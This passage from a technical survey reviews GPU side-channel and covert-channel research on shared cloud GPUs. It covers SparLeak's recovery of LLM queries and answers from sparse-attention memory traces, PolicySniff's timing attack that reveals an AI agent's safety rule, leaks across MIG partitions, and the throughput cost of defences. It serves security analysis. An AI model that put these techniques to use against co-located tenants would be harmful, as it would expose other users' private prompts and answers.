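Jin, Guo and Zhang used the TLB instead in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*. In February 2026 they described it as the first such attack between virtual machines that share a virtual GPU. Each entry in the larger TLBs covers 16 neighbouring pages, so a victim that handles a lot of data overwhelms the TLB less easily than the cache. The attacker counts how many of its own entries the victim has displaced in each TLB set.

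The test server had an A10, a data-centre GPU that several cloud providers rent out in shares. An attacker in one virtual machine identified, with an average accuracy of 91 percent, which of 100 websites a user in another had opened, though accuracy was only 45 percent for the two worst sites. The attacker could also find a hidden opponent in the game *Counter-Strike 2*, using the measurements to identify which of six hiding places the opponent was using on each of four maps.

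Pavlidakis and colleagues had written that the driver clears the TLB at each switch, but the attack would not work if that were true of every TLB level on a virtual GPU. NVIDIA concluded that the finding was not a bug, but told the researchers that its newer GPU architectures would isolate the TLB better.

### From memory pages to questions and answers

Neither of these attacks targeted language models. Chen and colleagues combined the two techniques because prefill and decode leave different traces. Prefill handles the whole query at once, so the attacker gets only a rough total of how heavily the model read each page of the system prompt. SparLeak estimates these totals from the L2 cache. In decode, the model produces one token every 50 to 70 milliseconds on the L20 GPU they used, which leaves enough time to check the TLB once per token and record which pages the model read.

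Both traces are imprecise because the GPU manages memory in pages, and each page holds the keys and values of several tokens. If a page holds ten tokens, a record of the model reading that page is consistent with 1,023 different selections, from any single token to all ten.

SparLeak partly compensates for this by using knowledge of how sparse attention usually behaves. In prefill, most reads of a heavily read page usually go to a few tokens, while reads of a less active page are spread more evenly. In decode, selected tokens tend to cluster, so a page among other active pages probably contains several of them. SparLeak uses these regularities to turn each page trace into a plausible pattern of selected tokens.

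A classifier then matches the pattern to text. The attacker trains it beforehand on patterns from its own queries and answers. For queries, the classifier picks a value from a list, such as one of 60 illnesses. For answers, it picks each token from a set of candidates that the attacker compiled from the training answers. It also uses the patterns of preceding steps to pick each token.

When Llama 3 8B selected tokens based on its internal activations, reconstruction raised the attacker's accuracy in identifying the illness from 67 percent with raw page traces to 84 percent. An attacker who knew exactly which tokens the model selected would have reached 87 percent. Reconstruction probably helps by converting the page trace into the form the classifier was trained on. It cannot add information about the victim that the trace lacks, and a classifier trained directly on page traces did about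 as well in a separate test.

Chen and colleagues tested three models (LongChat-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B), each with three selection methods, on medical, financial and legal data. On average, the attacker identified 90.9 percent of query attributes and 87.3 percent of answer tokens. The averages hide a wide spread, as these results for Llama 3 8B show:

| Attribute of the query | Possible values | Selection by activations | Selection by block scores | Selection by a trained predictor |
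|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illness | 60 | 84.1% | 88.4% | 98.7% |
| Age group | 8 | 62.0% | 77.9% | 97.1% |
| Blood type | 8 | 55.2% | 92.0% | 99.8% |
| Gender | 2 | 90.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Financial entity | 70 | 80.3% | 82.0% | 84.9% |
| Location in a legal query | 20 | 84.9% | 82.3% | 86.1% |

Even the lowest figure, 55.2 percent for blood type, is far above the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing among eight equally common values. Across all models and datasets, trained predictors leaked the most, with attacks succeeding 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.4 percent for selection by activations. Chen and colleagues suggest that more accurate selection produces clearer traces, which would mean that improving sparse attention could also make it leak more.

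The 87.3 percent score for answers means about 38 errors in an answer of 300 tokens, few enough to leave most sentences understandable. But the score counts every token equally, and some tokens in a medical or legal answer are easy to guess without any measurement. Restricting the choice to a list of candidates makes guessing even easier, a concern that Chen and colleagues address in supplementary experiments. The attack cannot recover a rare name or number whose tokens are not on the list.

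The queries were also more uniform than those of real users. Chen and colleagues generated the medical queries by inserting attributes such as age and blood type into templates. They kept training and test samples separate, but real users describe their symptoms less predictably, and many would not mention their blood type.

### What SparLeak assumes

The attacker's program has to run on the same unpartitioned GPU as the victim's. Partitioning the GPU with MIG would remove the shared L2 cache, but not necessarily every shared TLB. The attack slowed the victim by 1 to 3 percent during prefill and 4 to 6 percent during decode, which operators of a busy service could easily mistake for normal variation.

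The attack requires a public system prompt that is the same for every request and whose keys and values stay in the same memory pages. An application built from an open-source template could plausibly meet both conditions, because serving software often keeps the KV cache of a shared prompt. A provider could periodically move these keys and values to new pages. This should invalidate the attacker's calibration with only the overhead of a copy, although an attacker who can also send requests to the service might calibrate again.

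For each model, generating the classifiers' training data took about an hour for the 5,000 queries and between 13 and 20 hours for the answers. This assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model and knows how it selects tokens. Without that knowledge, an attacker could send queries to the victim's service and record the traces at the same time. Chen and colleagues still reached 91.0 percent for queries and 86.7 percent for answers this way. The attacker would have to be a customer of the service while sharing a GPU with it.

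Batching is a more serious obstacle. A busy server generates the next token for many requests in the same step, but Chen and colleagues do not report a batch size. SparLeak matches each decode measurement to a single generated token, which suggests that the model handled one request at a time. When requests in a batch share a system prompt, they all read from the same pages, and the attacker sees only their combined reads. If 16 requests each selected a tenth of the prompt's tokens at random, together they would read 81 percent of them (1 − 0.9¹⁶) and touch nearly every ten-token page. Real requests overlap more because they all tend to select certain tokens, so part of the pattern might remain visible. But the attacker would still have to work out which request caused which read.

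Page size also matters. Chen and colleagues estimate that a token's keys and values take up 10 to 30 kilobytes per layer and that a page holds between 64 kilobytes and 2 megabytes. They tested blurring with 5 to 20 tokens per page. At 20, success on the medical data fell to 57 percent without reconstruction, and reconstruction recovered much of the loss. But Jin and colleagues report that NVIDIA's programming platform uses 2-megabyte pages by default, which by Chen and colleagues' estimate would hold roughly 70 to 200 tokens of one layer. The TLB signal might be coarser still, since each entry covers 16 pages.

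The clarity of the L2 cache signal in prefill is also surprising, because a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each has 16 gigabytes of weights, which all pass through a cache of some tens of megabytes. Jin and colleagues chose the TLB partly because large workloads overwhelm the cache like this. A classifier could learn to ignore the weight traffic, which is much the same for every query, but it would have little margin for error.

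The evidence that the selected tokens reveal content is therefore stronger than the evidence that a neighbour can observe them on a busy server. Chen and colleagues recorded the true selections from their own copies of the models, rather than inferring them from a cache, and these selections predicted the text well. The evidence from measurements on a shared GPU is limited to one preprint, one type of GPU and apparently one request at a time.

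### Timing a model's choice of experts

Like sparse attention, the mixture-of-experts design is an optimisation that makes a model's work depend on its text. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Some serving software runs each selected expert separately, so a text takes longer to process when its tokens together use more experts.

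In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used this side channel to find out which safety rule an AI agent follows. An agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by deleting files or sending messages. The system prompt told the agent either to ask the user before any consequential action or to go ahead without asking. Knowing which agents don't ask could help an attacker who hides malicious instructions in a document, but Fu and colleagues did not test whether it makes such attacks more successful.

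The attacker shared an A100 with the agent and timed its own small kernels, using the method of Kim and colleagues. The server had processed and cached the rule before the measurements began, and the agent received the same task under both rules. The cached rule still affected how the model processed the task, including which experts it used and therefore how long it took.

The attacker identified which of two rules the agent was following with 94.2 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's accuracy for each rule. The attacker was still right 88.8 percent of the time on tasks where the agent made the same decision under either rule, so the decisions alone could not have revealed the rule.

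The test conditions favored the attacker, which knew both candidate rules, every task and the order of the requests, and had recorded each task under each rule on the same GPU. The agent handled one request at a time, and no third program interfered. The measurements tripled the agent's typical processing time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, so an operator who monitors response times would probably notice the attack. Pausing for 5 milliseconds between measurements instead of 1 cut the delay to about 50 percent, but accuracy fell to 62.5 percent.

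Removing this signal can take a lot of hardware time or hardly any. Fu and colleagues tested padding, which fills every step with the same amount of activity, by replaying the experts' activity on a programmable chip. Padding reduced the attacker to guessing but increased active time by 108 percent. If a GPU slowed down in the same proportion, it would keep 1/2.08, or about 48 percent, of its throughput.

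They also moved the rule out of the prompt. The model always proposed the action, and a separate trusted program then decided whether to ask the user. Every final decision stayed the same, and the attacker's classifier did no better than guessing. This fix adds no work on the GPU because the model no longer processes the rule. However, the program must reliably determine what each proposed action would do. That was easy with the experiment's fixed list of actions but would be harder for an agent with free use of its tools.

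Serving software that combines the selected experts into a fixed series of kernels may also help. Fu and colleagues examined 360 decode steps in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and found the same 216 kernel launches in every step. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they did not attack this version and their successful attack measured prefill rather than decode. Kernels launched in the same order can also still take different amounts of time.

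Other leaks would remain even if a model's work did not depend on its text. *TEXAS*, Motta's master's thesis of July 2026, measured delays in two units inside the SMs, one that reads image textures and one that copies data in the background. The victim's program competes for these units, and the combined delays identified its general type, such as a transformer (the design behind most language models), an image generator or cryptocurrency mining, with F1 scores above 0.90. Scores for identifying the exact model ranged from 0.63, when models had similar structures, to 0.96. Motta tested 30 models on three consumer GPUs and had to retrain the classifier for each GPU. The attack does not recover any text.

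### What it costs to remove the signal from sparse attention

Chen and colleagues used the financial data to test one defence, which replaces some of the selected tokens with random ones. They rated the answers with ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a text matches a reference answer. Attack success in the table is the average for queries and answers.

| Selected tokens replaced | LongChat-7B: attack success, ROUGE | Llama 3 8B: attack success, ROUGE | Qwen3-8B: attack success, ROUGE |
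|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89.5%, 0.43 | 90.1%, 0.48 | 91.2%, 0.42 |
| 10% | 85.4%, 0.38 | 84.9%, 0.35 | 87.3%, 0.37 |
| 20% | 82.1%, 0.32 | 79.9%, 0.24 | 81.1%, 0.35 |
| 30% | 76.2%, 0.21 | 72.7%, 0.16 | 76.0%, 0.26 |

At the highest setting, Llama 3 8B lost two thirds of its ROUGE score and the attack still succeeded 73 percent of the time. The model reads as many tokens as before, so a provider that counted only tokens per GPU-hour would see no loss. But if customers reject the answers or ask again, the useful work per GPU-hour falls.

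Dense attention removes the dependence on content completely, because the model reads every stored token regardless of the text. If sparse attention had selected 10 percent of the tokens, dense attention reads ten times as much from the KV cache. Let *f* be the share of decode time that these reads take under sparse attention. The rest of the work stays the same, so the new decode time, relative to the old, is

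1 − f + 10f

Chen and colleagues do not report *f* or any measured overhead for dense attention, so the following figures are only an illustration. If *f* is 0.2, decode takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 times as long with dense attention. This could happen on a GPU that holds 16 gigabytes of weights and a 40-gigabyte KV cache for many requests. Each step reads the weights and 4 gigabytes of the cache under sparse attention, 20 gigabytes in all, and the weights and the whole cache under dense attention, 56 gigabytes in all. If memory reads limit the speed, the ratio of useful work falls to 1/2.8, about 0.36.

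A provider could also keep all the selected tokens and read some random ones in addition, as decoys. This should protect the quality of the answers better than replacing tokens, since the model can ignore what it reads as a decoy. Chen and colleagues mention such dummy reads as an option but give no measurements. The same formula, with 2 or 5 in place of 10, gives the decode time relative to sparse attention without decoys:

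| Share of decode time spent on these reads (*f*) | Twice the data | Five times the data | Ten times the data (dense) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 5.50 |

The share *f* rises with longer prompts and larger batches, because every request has its own KV cache to read while all requests in a batch share one pass through the weights. The defence therefore reduces throughput most for the long prompts that sparse attention was designed for. With short prompts, a provider could switch sparse attention off and lose little throughput.

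Dense attention also exposes the length of the text, because a longer prompt takes up more memory pages and another user of the same GPU can still count the decode steps of an answer.

Other defences restrict what a neighbour can measure without changing the model. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting access to precise timers, but SparLeak's L2 cache technique detects displaced data without a timer. Jin and colleagues propose that NVIDIA's virtual GPU software clear the TLB after every turn. They warn that this may be too slow because each program would have to look up its translations again, but they give no figure. If this delay were 0.1 milliseconds, the switch time assumed earlier for time slicing, the throughput loss would again be about 5 percent, much less than with dense attention. The software would also have to clear the L2 cache.

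A provider could instead keep sparse attention and give each tenant a private GPU. In the example where *f* is 0.2, dense attention on a fully busy shared GPU does 36 percent of the useful work that sparse attention would. A private GPU running sparse attention does more than that if its tenant keeps it busy more than 36 percent of the time. It also hides the length of the answers from other tenants, since they no longer share the chip.

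## Leaks across hardware partitions

Giving each small tenant a private GPU is wasteful. MIG partitions, which NVIDIA recommended in its reply to Kim and colleagues, are cheaper, but between 2023 and 2026 four research teams found signals that pass from one partition to another.

### What NVIDIA claims for MIG

NVIDIA promises a separate path through the entire memory system and names four parts of it: network ports, cache banks, memory controllers and memory lines. In its A100 white paper, NVIDIA claims more broadly that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients", as quoted by Zhang, Allen and colleagues in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023). NVIDIA introduced a second generation of MIG with the H100 in 2022, designed partly for confidential computing. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA describes cache side channels as mitigated in that design.

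These promises cover more than the four named parts. NVIDIA's list omits the TLBs, the bus to the CPU and the driver. Most known leaks between instances come from parts not on the list.

### The last-level TLB

GPUs store address translations at several levels. On the A100 and the smaller A30, the first two levels serve groups of SMs, and MIG keeps each group within one instance. The third level serves the whole chip. Zhang and colleagues mapped all three levels on a GPU without MIG, then repeated the measurements inside an instance. The third level had the same size and structure in both cases, so MIG had not divided it. Further tests confirmed that a program in one instance could evict another instance's translations.

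Ordinary programs rarely use this third level. The second level can hold translations for 64 gigabytes of memory, and no instance on these GPUs has more than 40. A program that has finished starting up therefore finds nearly all its translations in the first two levels. This makes the third level well suited to a covert channel, because a sender who deliberately overloads it encounters almost no other traffic.

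The third level has two halves. The sender disturbs one half to send a 0 and the other to send a 1, while the receiver times its own reads. A read takes less than 850 clock cycles if the translation is still there and more than 1,250 if it is gone. In the laboratory, the channel carried 31,470 bits a second with 0.21 percent errors, which gives a capacity of about 30,800 bits a second. The fastest speed without any errors was 18,040 bits a second.

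Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Puzl Cloud, a commercial provider that rented out MIG instances. They registered several accounts and managed to place three of them on the same A100. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one included co-location on a commercial service. But they controlled all three accounts, so they did not show that an attacker could get onto the same GPU as a particular customer.

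The channel ran at 31,360 bits per second in the cloud, and its speed hardly changed when the third tenant trained an image model. When the sender's own instance trained such a model, the speed fell to 25,420 bits per second and the error rate rose to 0.47 percent. The sender and the training program took turns running within the instance, and some switches between them came in the middle of a bit.

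A channel that carries 25,420 bits a second is a serious threat to small secrets but too slow to be a good way to steal a model. A malicious program hidden in a tenant's software could use it to send out a 256-bit encryption key in a hundredth of a second. Sending the 16 gigabytes of weights of a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 58 days.

The side channel through the same TLB is narrower. Machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow each load models and data in a characteristic way at startup. Zhang and colleagues recorded TLB activity during the first 30 seconds of training, and their classifier distinguished six frameworks without error, even when the victim trained a different model or used different images. Once training is under way, the victim seldom uses the TLB's third level, so an attacker who starts recording then sees very little.

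Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket, but the researchers had heard nothing further by the time they published. Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA has since mitigated the TLB side channel on Hopper GPUs, but they cite an NVIDIA white paper for this, not a test.

### The bus, the memory clock and the video engines

Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Veiled Pathways*, examined the parts of a GPU outside its compute units and caches. Only one of the leaks they found, through the PCIe bus between GPU and CPU, crosses between MIG instances. They reported their findings to NVIDIA in February 2024.

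On an A100 split into seven instances, the time one instance took to copy data from the CPU grew roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying, because MIG instances share the bus. A covert channel based on this contention reached 6,800 bits a second with 3.3 percent errors, which gives it a capacity of about 5,400 bits a second.

Bus traffic also revealed which language model a neighbour was running. The victim's model did not fit into GPU memory, so its software kept some of the weights in CPU memory and fetched them during inference. Each model produces its own pattern of transfers. The attacker could observe this pattern without timing anything, because NVIDIA's management library lets ordinary users read how much traffic the bus carried in the last 20 milliseconds. A classifier picked the right model out of 12 with 93.75 percent accuracy.

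Gu and colleagues point out that a model that fits entirely in GPU memory causes little bus traffic during inference, which makes the attack difficult. But a model is less likely to fit in the memory of a single partition. Each of the seven instances in the bus test had 10 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

The other leaks in *Veiled Pathways* appeared under MPS. An RTX 3080, a consumer card, runs its memory at 405 megahertz when idle and at 9,251 when any program launches a kernel, even an empty one. Other users can look up the current frequency, so a sender can signal by raising it for longer or shorter periods. This channel carries only half a bit per second. Miao and colleagues argue that dividing the memory between tenants would not stop the leak, since all the memory runs on one clock. That is plausible, but they did not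 test the channel between MIG instances or on a data-centre GPU.

GPUs also contain separate engines for video and images, and users can check how busy they are. An attacker could use the load on the video decoder to tell, with 89 percent accuracy, which of 40 websites a user had opened. Adding the free-memory query that Naghibijouybari and colleagues had used raised the accuracy to 98 percent. According to Miao and colleagues, MIG gives each instance its own share of these engines, so this leak should not cross a partition.

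### Memory barriers on Hopper GPUs

*Behind Bars* concerns the L2 cache, one of the four parts that NVIDIA does name. Prime+Probe fails between instances because their reads and writes never evict each other's data. However, Gu and colleagues found that whenever a program ends and the GPU discards its state, the GPU also empties the L2 cache of every instance. Programs end too rarely for this to reveal much, but the other tenants have to fetch their data again, which contradicts the claim that one client cannot affect another's work.

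The useful signal comes from memory barriers. A GPU may perform a program's reads and writes out of order. A memory barrier is a command that forces all reads and writes before it to finish before any after it begin. Some barriers apply only to a small group of threads, while others apply to the whole GPU or the whole computer. Gu and colleagues found that the wider barriers affect the L2 slices of all instances, including those of other tenants.

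They discovered this with a program that only counted and so should have hardly used the L2 cache. NVIDIA's profiling tool recorded about 2,000 requests to the cache while the neighbouring instance was idle. When a program in that instance launched kernels one after another, the number rose to about 43,000, and nearly all the additional requests were barriers that the counting program had not issued. On Hopper GPUs, every kernel launch triggers barriers, as does freeing, copying or clearing GPU memory.

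An attacker normally can't use the profiling tool, so Gu and colleagues looked for an effect on timing. Ordinary reads became 0.6 percent slower on average when a neighbour launched kernels, but individual timings varied too much to be useful. Reads that guarantee a stricter order became 0.7 percent slower, or about 11 clock cycles on a read of roughly 1,570. Their timings were much steadier, so the slowdown was clear enough to show when the neighbour was launching kernels.

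The number of barriers depended only on how often the neighbour launched kernels, not on the kernels' size. An attacker therefore learns the timing of the victim's work but nothing directly about its data.

In the covert channel, the sender launched kernels to send a 1 and paused to send a 0. Its capacity peaked at 1,570 bits a second, about a twentieth of what the TLB channel achieved. Other tenants reduce it further, because the attacker can't tell whose barriers have slowed a read. Gu and colleagues measured the capacity with one or two other programs on the same GPU:

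| Kernel launches per second by each other program | Capacity with one other program (bits a second) | Capacity with two other programs (bits a second) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 930 |
| 2,000 | 1,050 | 870 |
| 3,000 | 970 | 770 |

Even the noisiest setting left about half the capacity, but neighbours that run language models could be noisier. A run of GPT-Neo 1.3B made 19,000 launches in no more than three seconds, which suggests more than 6,000 a second. Gu and colleagues also did not repeat their attacks on language models with other programs running, so the scores for those attacks apply to a GPU that only the attacker and the victim use.

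The classifier's F1 score of 94.28 percent also comes from identifying 20 small language models, each with up to about 3 billion parameters.

Gu and colleagues also measured the length of answers. GPT-Neo 1.3B took between 1.7 and 1.9 seconds to generate 30 to 32 tokens, or about 0.06 seconds per token. The attacker took a reading every 0.2 milliseconds, or about 300 per token. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker found the exact number of tokens 97.4 percent of the time, compared with about 1.4 percent for random guessing among the 71 possible lengths.

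Prompt length was harder to measure. For the same model, the attacker could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, or 11 words, with just over 90 percent accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B leaked even less. Prompt and answer length together may still indicate the type of task. A long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary, and a short prompt with a long answer suggests that the user asked for new text.

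Both measurements assume a batch size of one. Gu and colleagues consider this realistic because people mainly use MIG for lightly loaded models, while services with many users need larger GPUs. The assumption is reasonable for a small private assistant, but a provider that wants to make full use of an instance would still have a reason to batch requests.

In three smaller experiments, an attacker inferred information other than language models' names and lengths. It could tell which of five social networks a program was analysing, with an F1 score of 98.4 percent, and whether a traffic camera image showed light or heavy traffic, with a score of 83 percent. It also identified which of 20 prompts a mixture-of-experts model had received, with a score of 99 percent. All 20 prompts had the same number of tokens, so the attacker could not have distinguished them by length. However, it had recorded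 every prompt beforehand, and the experiment did not show that it could recognise a new one.

The attack works on the H100 and the H200, and changing the driver or the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, made no difference. On the A100 and the A30, barriers also slow reads in other instances, but launching a kernel does not trigger a barrier. The covert channel therefore works on these older GPUs, but the attacks on language models do not. A provider that replaces A100s with H100s may remove the TLB leak, if NVIDIA's statement about Hopper is right, but become vulnerable to the attacks on language models.

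Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report and asked them to delay publication by three months, but gave no details of any plan for Hopper. It said that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, isolates MIG instances more strongly and weakens the signal. Gu and colleagues did not test a Blackwell GPU. They also informed AMD, whose MI300X has a similar partitioning feature that they could not test. AMD planned to advise its customers to follow the usual precautions against side channels.

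### Page migration on Grace Hopper

*PAGE404*, released in October 2026, deals with the GH200, also called Grace Hopper, which joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but more slowly than its own. To speed up repeated reads, the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of CPU memory. After 256 reads, it notifies the driver, which moves the page to GPU memory. Programs with more data than the GPU can hold, such as a language model with a very large KV cache, benefit without any effort by their developers.

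The GH200 has only 256 of these counters, arranged in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 megabytes, so together they can track 512 megabytes of CPU memory. MIG does not divide the counters among tenants, so a program that reads from many regions takes over counters that other tenants were using, and those tenants' counts restart from zero.

This makes an attack similar to Prime+Probe possible. The attacker reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, waits, and then completes the count. If the page moves to the GPU, nobody has taken the counter in the meantime. If the page stays where it is, another program has used the same set. A covert channel based on this effect carried 8,500 bits a second with 1.5 percent errors. The capacity formula gives

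8,500 × (1 − H(0.015)) = 8,500 × (1 − 0.112) ≈ 7,500 bits a second

Using two sets of counters in parallel raised the raw speed to 15,500 bits a second and the error rate to about 5 percent, which gives a capacity of about 11,100 bits a second. These capacities are approximate because the formula covers only flipped bits, but the researchers also counted lost and extra bits as errors.

The other leak is through the driver. Each tenant works in a separate container, but all containers share the same driver on the CPU. The driver handles requests to move pages in the order it receives them, so other tenants' page faults, memory allocations and kernel launches can delay an attacker's request to move a page. The attacker reads that page repeatedly and counts the reads it makes before the page has moved. The count is usually between 20 and 30, and a higher count means that the driver was busy.

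The covert channel through the driver carried 8,100 bits a second with 4 percent errors, which gives it an error-corrected capacity of about 6,100 bits a second. It worked in about half of the runs, because the sender can't precisely control how busy the driver is.

For the side channels, the researchers recorded each candidate program many times and trained classifiers on the recordings. The best F1 scores were:

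| What the victim was running | Number of candidates | Source of the signal | F1 score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPU sample programs from NVIDIA | 25 | Driver | 93.6% |
| Language models | 20 | Driver | 93.7% |
| CPU benchmarks | 25 | Driver | 89.0% |
| GPU benchmarks that use CPU memory | 10 | Counters | 94.5% |

*PAGE404* used the same 20 language models as Gu and colleagues, and the scores are almost equal. But its signal comes from the driver, mainly when the victim's program starts and loads its model, whereas barriers reveal a model while it is working. A service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks rarely gives an attacker the chance to observe it loading.

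One test avoided a common weakness of such experiments, which is that the training and test recordings come from the same machine. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a GH200 rented from the provider Lambda, with different driver and software versions. It still identified 72 percent of the runs correctly, compared with 5 percent for guessing. An attacker could therefore train a classifier on one cloud and use it on another, though with more errors.

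The result for CPU benchmarks is surprising because the victim did not use the GPU. The researchers attribute it to a lock that the driver needs to read a program's memory map. As they describe it, however, the lock delays the driver when another thread of the same process is changing its memory, and the attacker and the victim are separate processes. Some of the delay may come from elsewhere in the operating system, such as competition for CPU time. This uncertainty doesn't invalidate the measurements, but it makes it harder to predict which fix would work.

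*PAGE404* also reports estimating prompt length with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but that figure is for the prompt and answer together. The attacker identified when the victim's program shut down after answering and converted the elapsed time into tokens. The test used 20 prompts of 8 to 18 tokens, with answers of 9 to 128 tokens, so nearly all the variation in length was in the answers.

Several conditions made this estimate easier than it would be in practice. The test model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, took about 40 seconds to generate 128 tokens, or 0.3 seconds per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.4 seconds. A faster server could produce dozens of tokens in that time. The prompts in the test data were apparently the same as those in the training data. The estimate also depended on the server shutting down after each answer, which a server that stays ready for the next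 request would not do. Gu and colleagues measured answer length more precisely and without relying on a shutdown.

### NVIDIA's reply and the researchers' answer

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings in *PAGE404* but did not consider them a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse and that tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink, the fast connection between the processors. The researchers respond that their attacks do not require a shared NVLink, and that on systems with several GH200 modules, tenants can still delay each other through the driver and memory management.

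The researchers have the better argument on the second reason, because they measured signals from both the counters and the driver between separate MIG instances. NVIDIA's point would hold only if NVIDIA means that strangers should never share a GH200. That would be sensible advice, but it would also mean that MIG does not separate strangers on this product.

NVIDIA's first reason is stronger. The attacks identified programs from a list and estimated the length of a text, but recovered none of the text. The reviewers who accepted the paper also noted that recovering a model's inputs or outputs would have made it more convincing. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use the counters to measure, to within 5 percent, how often a victim had read a region of memory, which would be a finer signal.

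How much a coarse leak matters depends on the tenant. Most companies have little need to hide which public model they run, though its name could help an attacker choose a technique known to work against it. The covert channels carry thousands of bits a second, but they require a malicious program inside the victim's instance, so a tenant that runs software from many outside suppliers has more reason to worry about them than one that runs only its own.

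### What it would cost to close these leaks

Researchers have built and timed a defence against only the TLB leak. Zhang and colleagues ran a program in an instance no tenant was using. It monitored the third-level TLB, where ordinary programs cause little activity, and flooded it with evictions when it detected unusual traffic. This disrupted the covert channel, and another tenant's training run took about 79 minutes with or without the monitor.

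The monitor caused no slowdown, but it occupied an instance that the provider could have rented out. If the monitor takes up the smallest instance of an otherwise full A100, the ratio of useful work falls to 6/7, or 0.86, and the provider needs a sixth more GPUs. On an A30, which splits into at most four instances, the ratio is 0.75. If the chosen partition leaves a small instance free anyway, the only expense is some electricity.

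Closing the leak through the bus would mean giving each instance a fixed share of it. Miao and colleagues expect this to reduce throughput but did not measure by how much. A program in one of seven instances would get a seventh of the bus even when the other six were not using it. Let *f* be the share of its running time that the program spends waiting for the bus when it has the bus to itself. With a fixed share, its running time, relative to before, becomes

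1 − f + 7f

If *f* is 0.1, the program takes 1.6 times as long. A program that constantly fetches its weights from CPU memory would slow down much more, while one that keeps everything in GPU memory would barely slow down. If all seven instances are using the bus constantly, each already gets about a seventh of the bandwidth, so the rule has almost no effect on their speed.

A tenant could defend against the attack in *Behind Bars* by hiding its kernel launches among additional barriers. Gu and colleagues suggest renting a second instance that issues barriers at random. For a tenant with a single small instance, this doubles the hardware needed for the same work, a ratio of 0.5. The barriers would also have to be frequent, because half of the channel's capacity remained when two other programs each made 3,000 launches a second. A program that only issues barriers can produce more than four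 times as many as one that constantly launches kernels. In the experiments, however, such a program slowed ordinary reads in another instance by up to 3.2 percent, so the defence would also slow the tenant's neighbours.

The tenant could instead add the barriers to its own program, so it wouldn't need the second instance. Gu and colleagues warn that barriers slow reads and writes much more in the instance that runs them than in other instances. They did not measure the slowdown for a language model.

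Another option is to combine many short kernels into a few long ones, which gives the attacker fewer launches to observe. This need not reduce throughput, and other researchers have proposed it to make programs faster. But it takes engineering work, and many programs depend on NVIDIA's closed libraries, which use short kernels and which a tenant cannot rewrite. Combining kernels should hide a model's identity better than it hides the length of its answers, because an attacker could still count the tokens even if the model launched only one kernel per token.

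*PAGE404* proposes dividing the counters among the instances and isolating their use of the driver, but does not report measurements of how much either would slow programs. Dividing the counters requires new hardware. With seven instances, each would get about 36 counters, enough to track 73 megabytes of CPU memory instead of 512. Programs that read widely from CPU memory might then wait longer for their pages to move, but other programs would not slow down.

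Isolating the driver is harder. Reserving a fixed part of the driver's time for each instance would waste time whenever an instance had no requests, as fixed time slices do on a GPU. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA does not yet support it on the GH200's type of CPU. The researchers also suspect that the delays would reappear in the program that coordinates these drivers. They cite *MIGraine*, another 2026 study, which found a leak through page faults between MIG instances even when each was a separate virtual GPU.

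Tenants can avoid part of the problem. The counters record only reads from CPU memory, and the researchers had to modify their benchmark programs to make them use it. A tenant whose model and KV cache fit in its instance's own memory therefore reveals nothing through the counters, without losing throughput, though it still has to use the shared driver.

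## How much capacity hardware partitions leave unused

A provider that splits a GPU with MIG loses throughput even if it adds none of these defences. Some SMs belong to no instance. Instances come in a few fixed sizes, so many tenants rent more than they need. Free slices don't always combine into the size the next tenant wants, and a busy tenant can't use an idle neighbour's slices.

### SMs and memory that belong to no instance

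NVIDIA describes a 40-gigabyte A100 as having eight memory slices and seven SM slices. The smallest instance takes one of each, so seven instances use all the SM slices and leave an eighth of the memory and L2 cache unassigned.

MIG also leaves 10 of an A100's 108 SMs idle. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG* shows that the smallest instance has 14 SMs, so seven of them have 98. A single instance that spans the whole GPU has only 98 too, so an operator who turns MIG on loses 10 SMs even without dividing the GPU.

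Exact counts for other GPUs are harder to find because NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists only fractions, which can mislead. On the H100, it lists one seventh of the SMs for both the smallest instance and a version with twice the memory, but the first has 16 SMs and the second 26. Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured these counts on the 96-gigabyte H100 in a Grace Hopper module in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*. They gave an instance a growing number of equal pieces of work, each large enough to fill one SM, until the running time doubled. At that point one piece had to wait for a free SM, so the instance had one SM fewer than there were pieces. A reference page titled *nvidia-smi*, which reproduces the output of NVIDIA's management tool, lists the same counts for an 80-gigabyte H100.

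| GPU | Division | SMs in instances | SMs unused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A100 (108 SMs) | Seven smallest instances | 98 | 9.3% |
| A100 | One full-size instance | 98 | 9.3% |
| H100 (132 SMs) | Seven smallest instances | 112 | 15.2% |
| H100 | Four small instances with double memory | 104 | 21.2% |
| H100 | Two instances of 60 SMs | 120 | 9.1% |
| H100 | One instance of 64 SMs and one of 60 | 124 | 6.1% |
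| H100 | One full-size instance | 132 | 0% |
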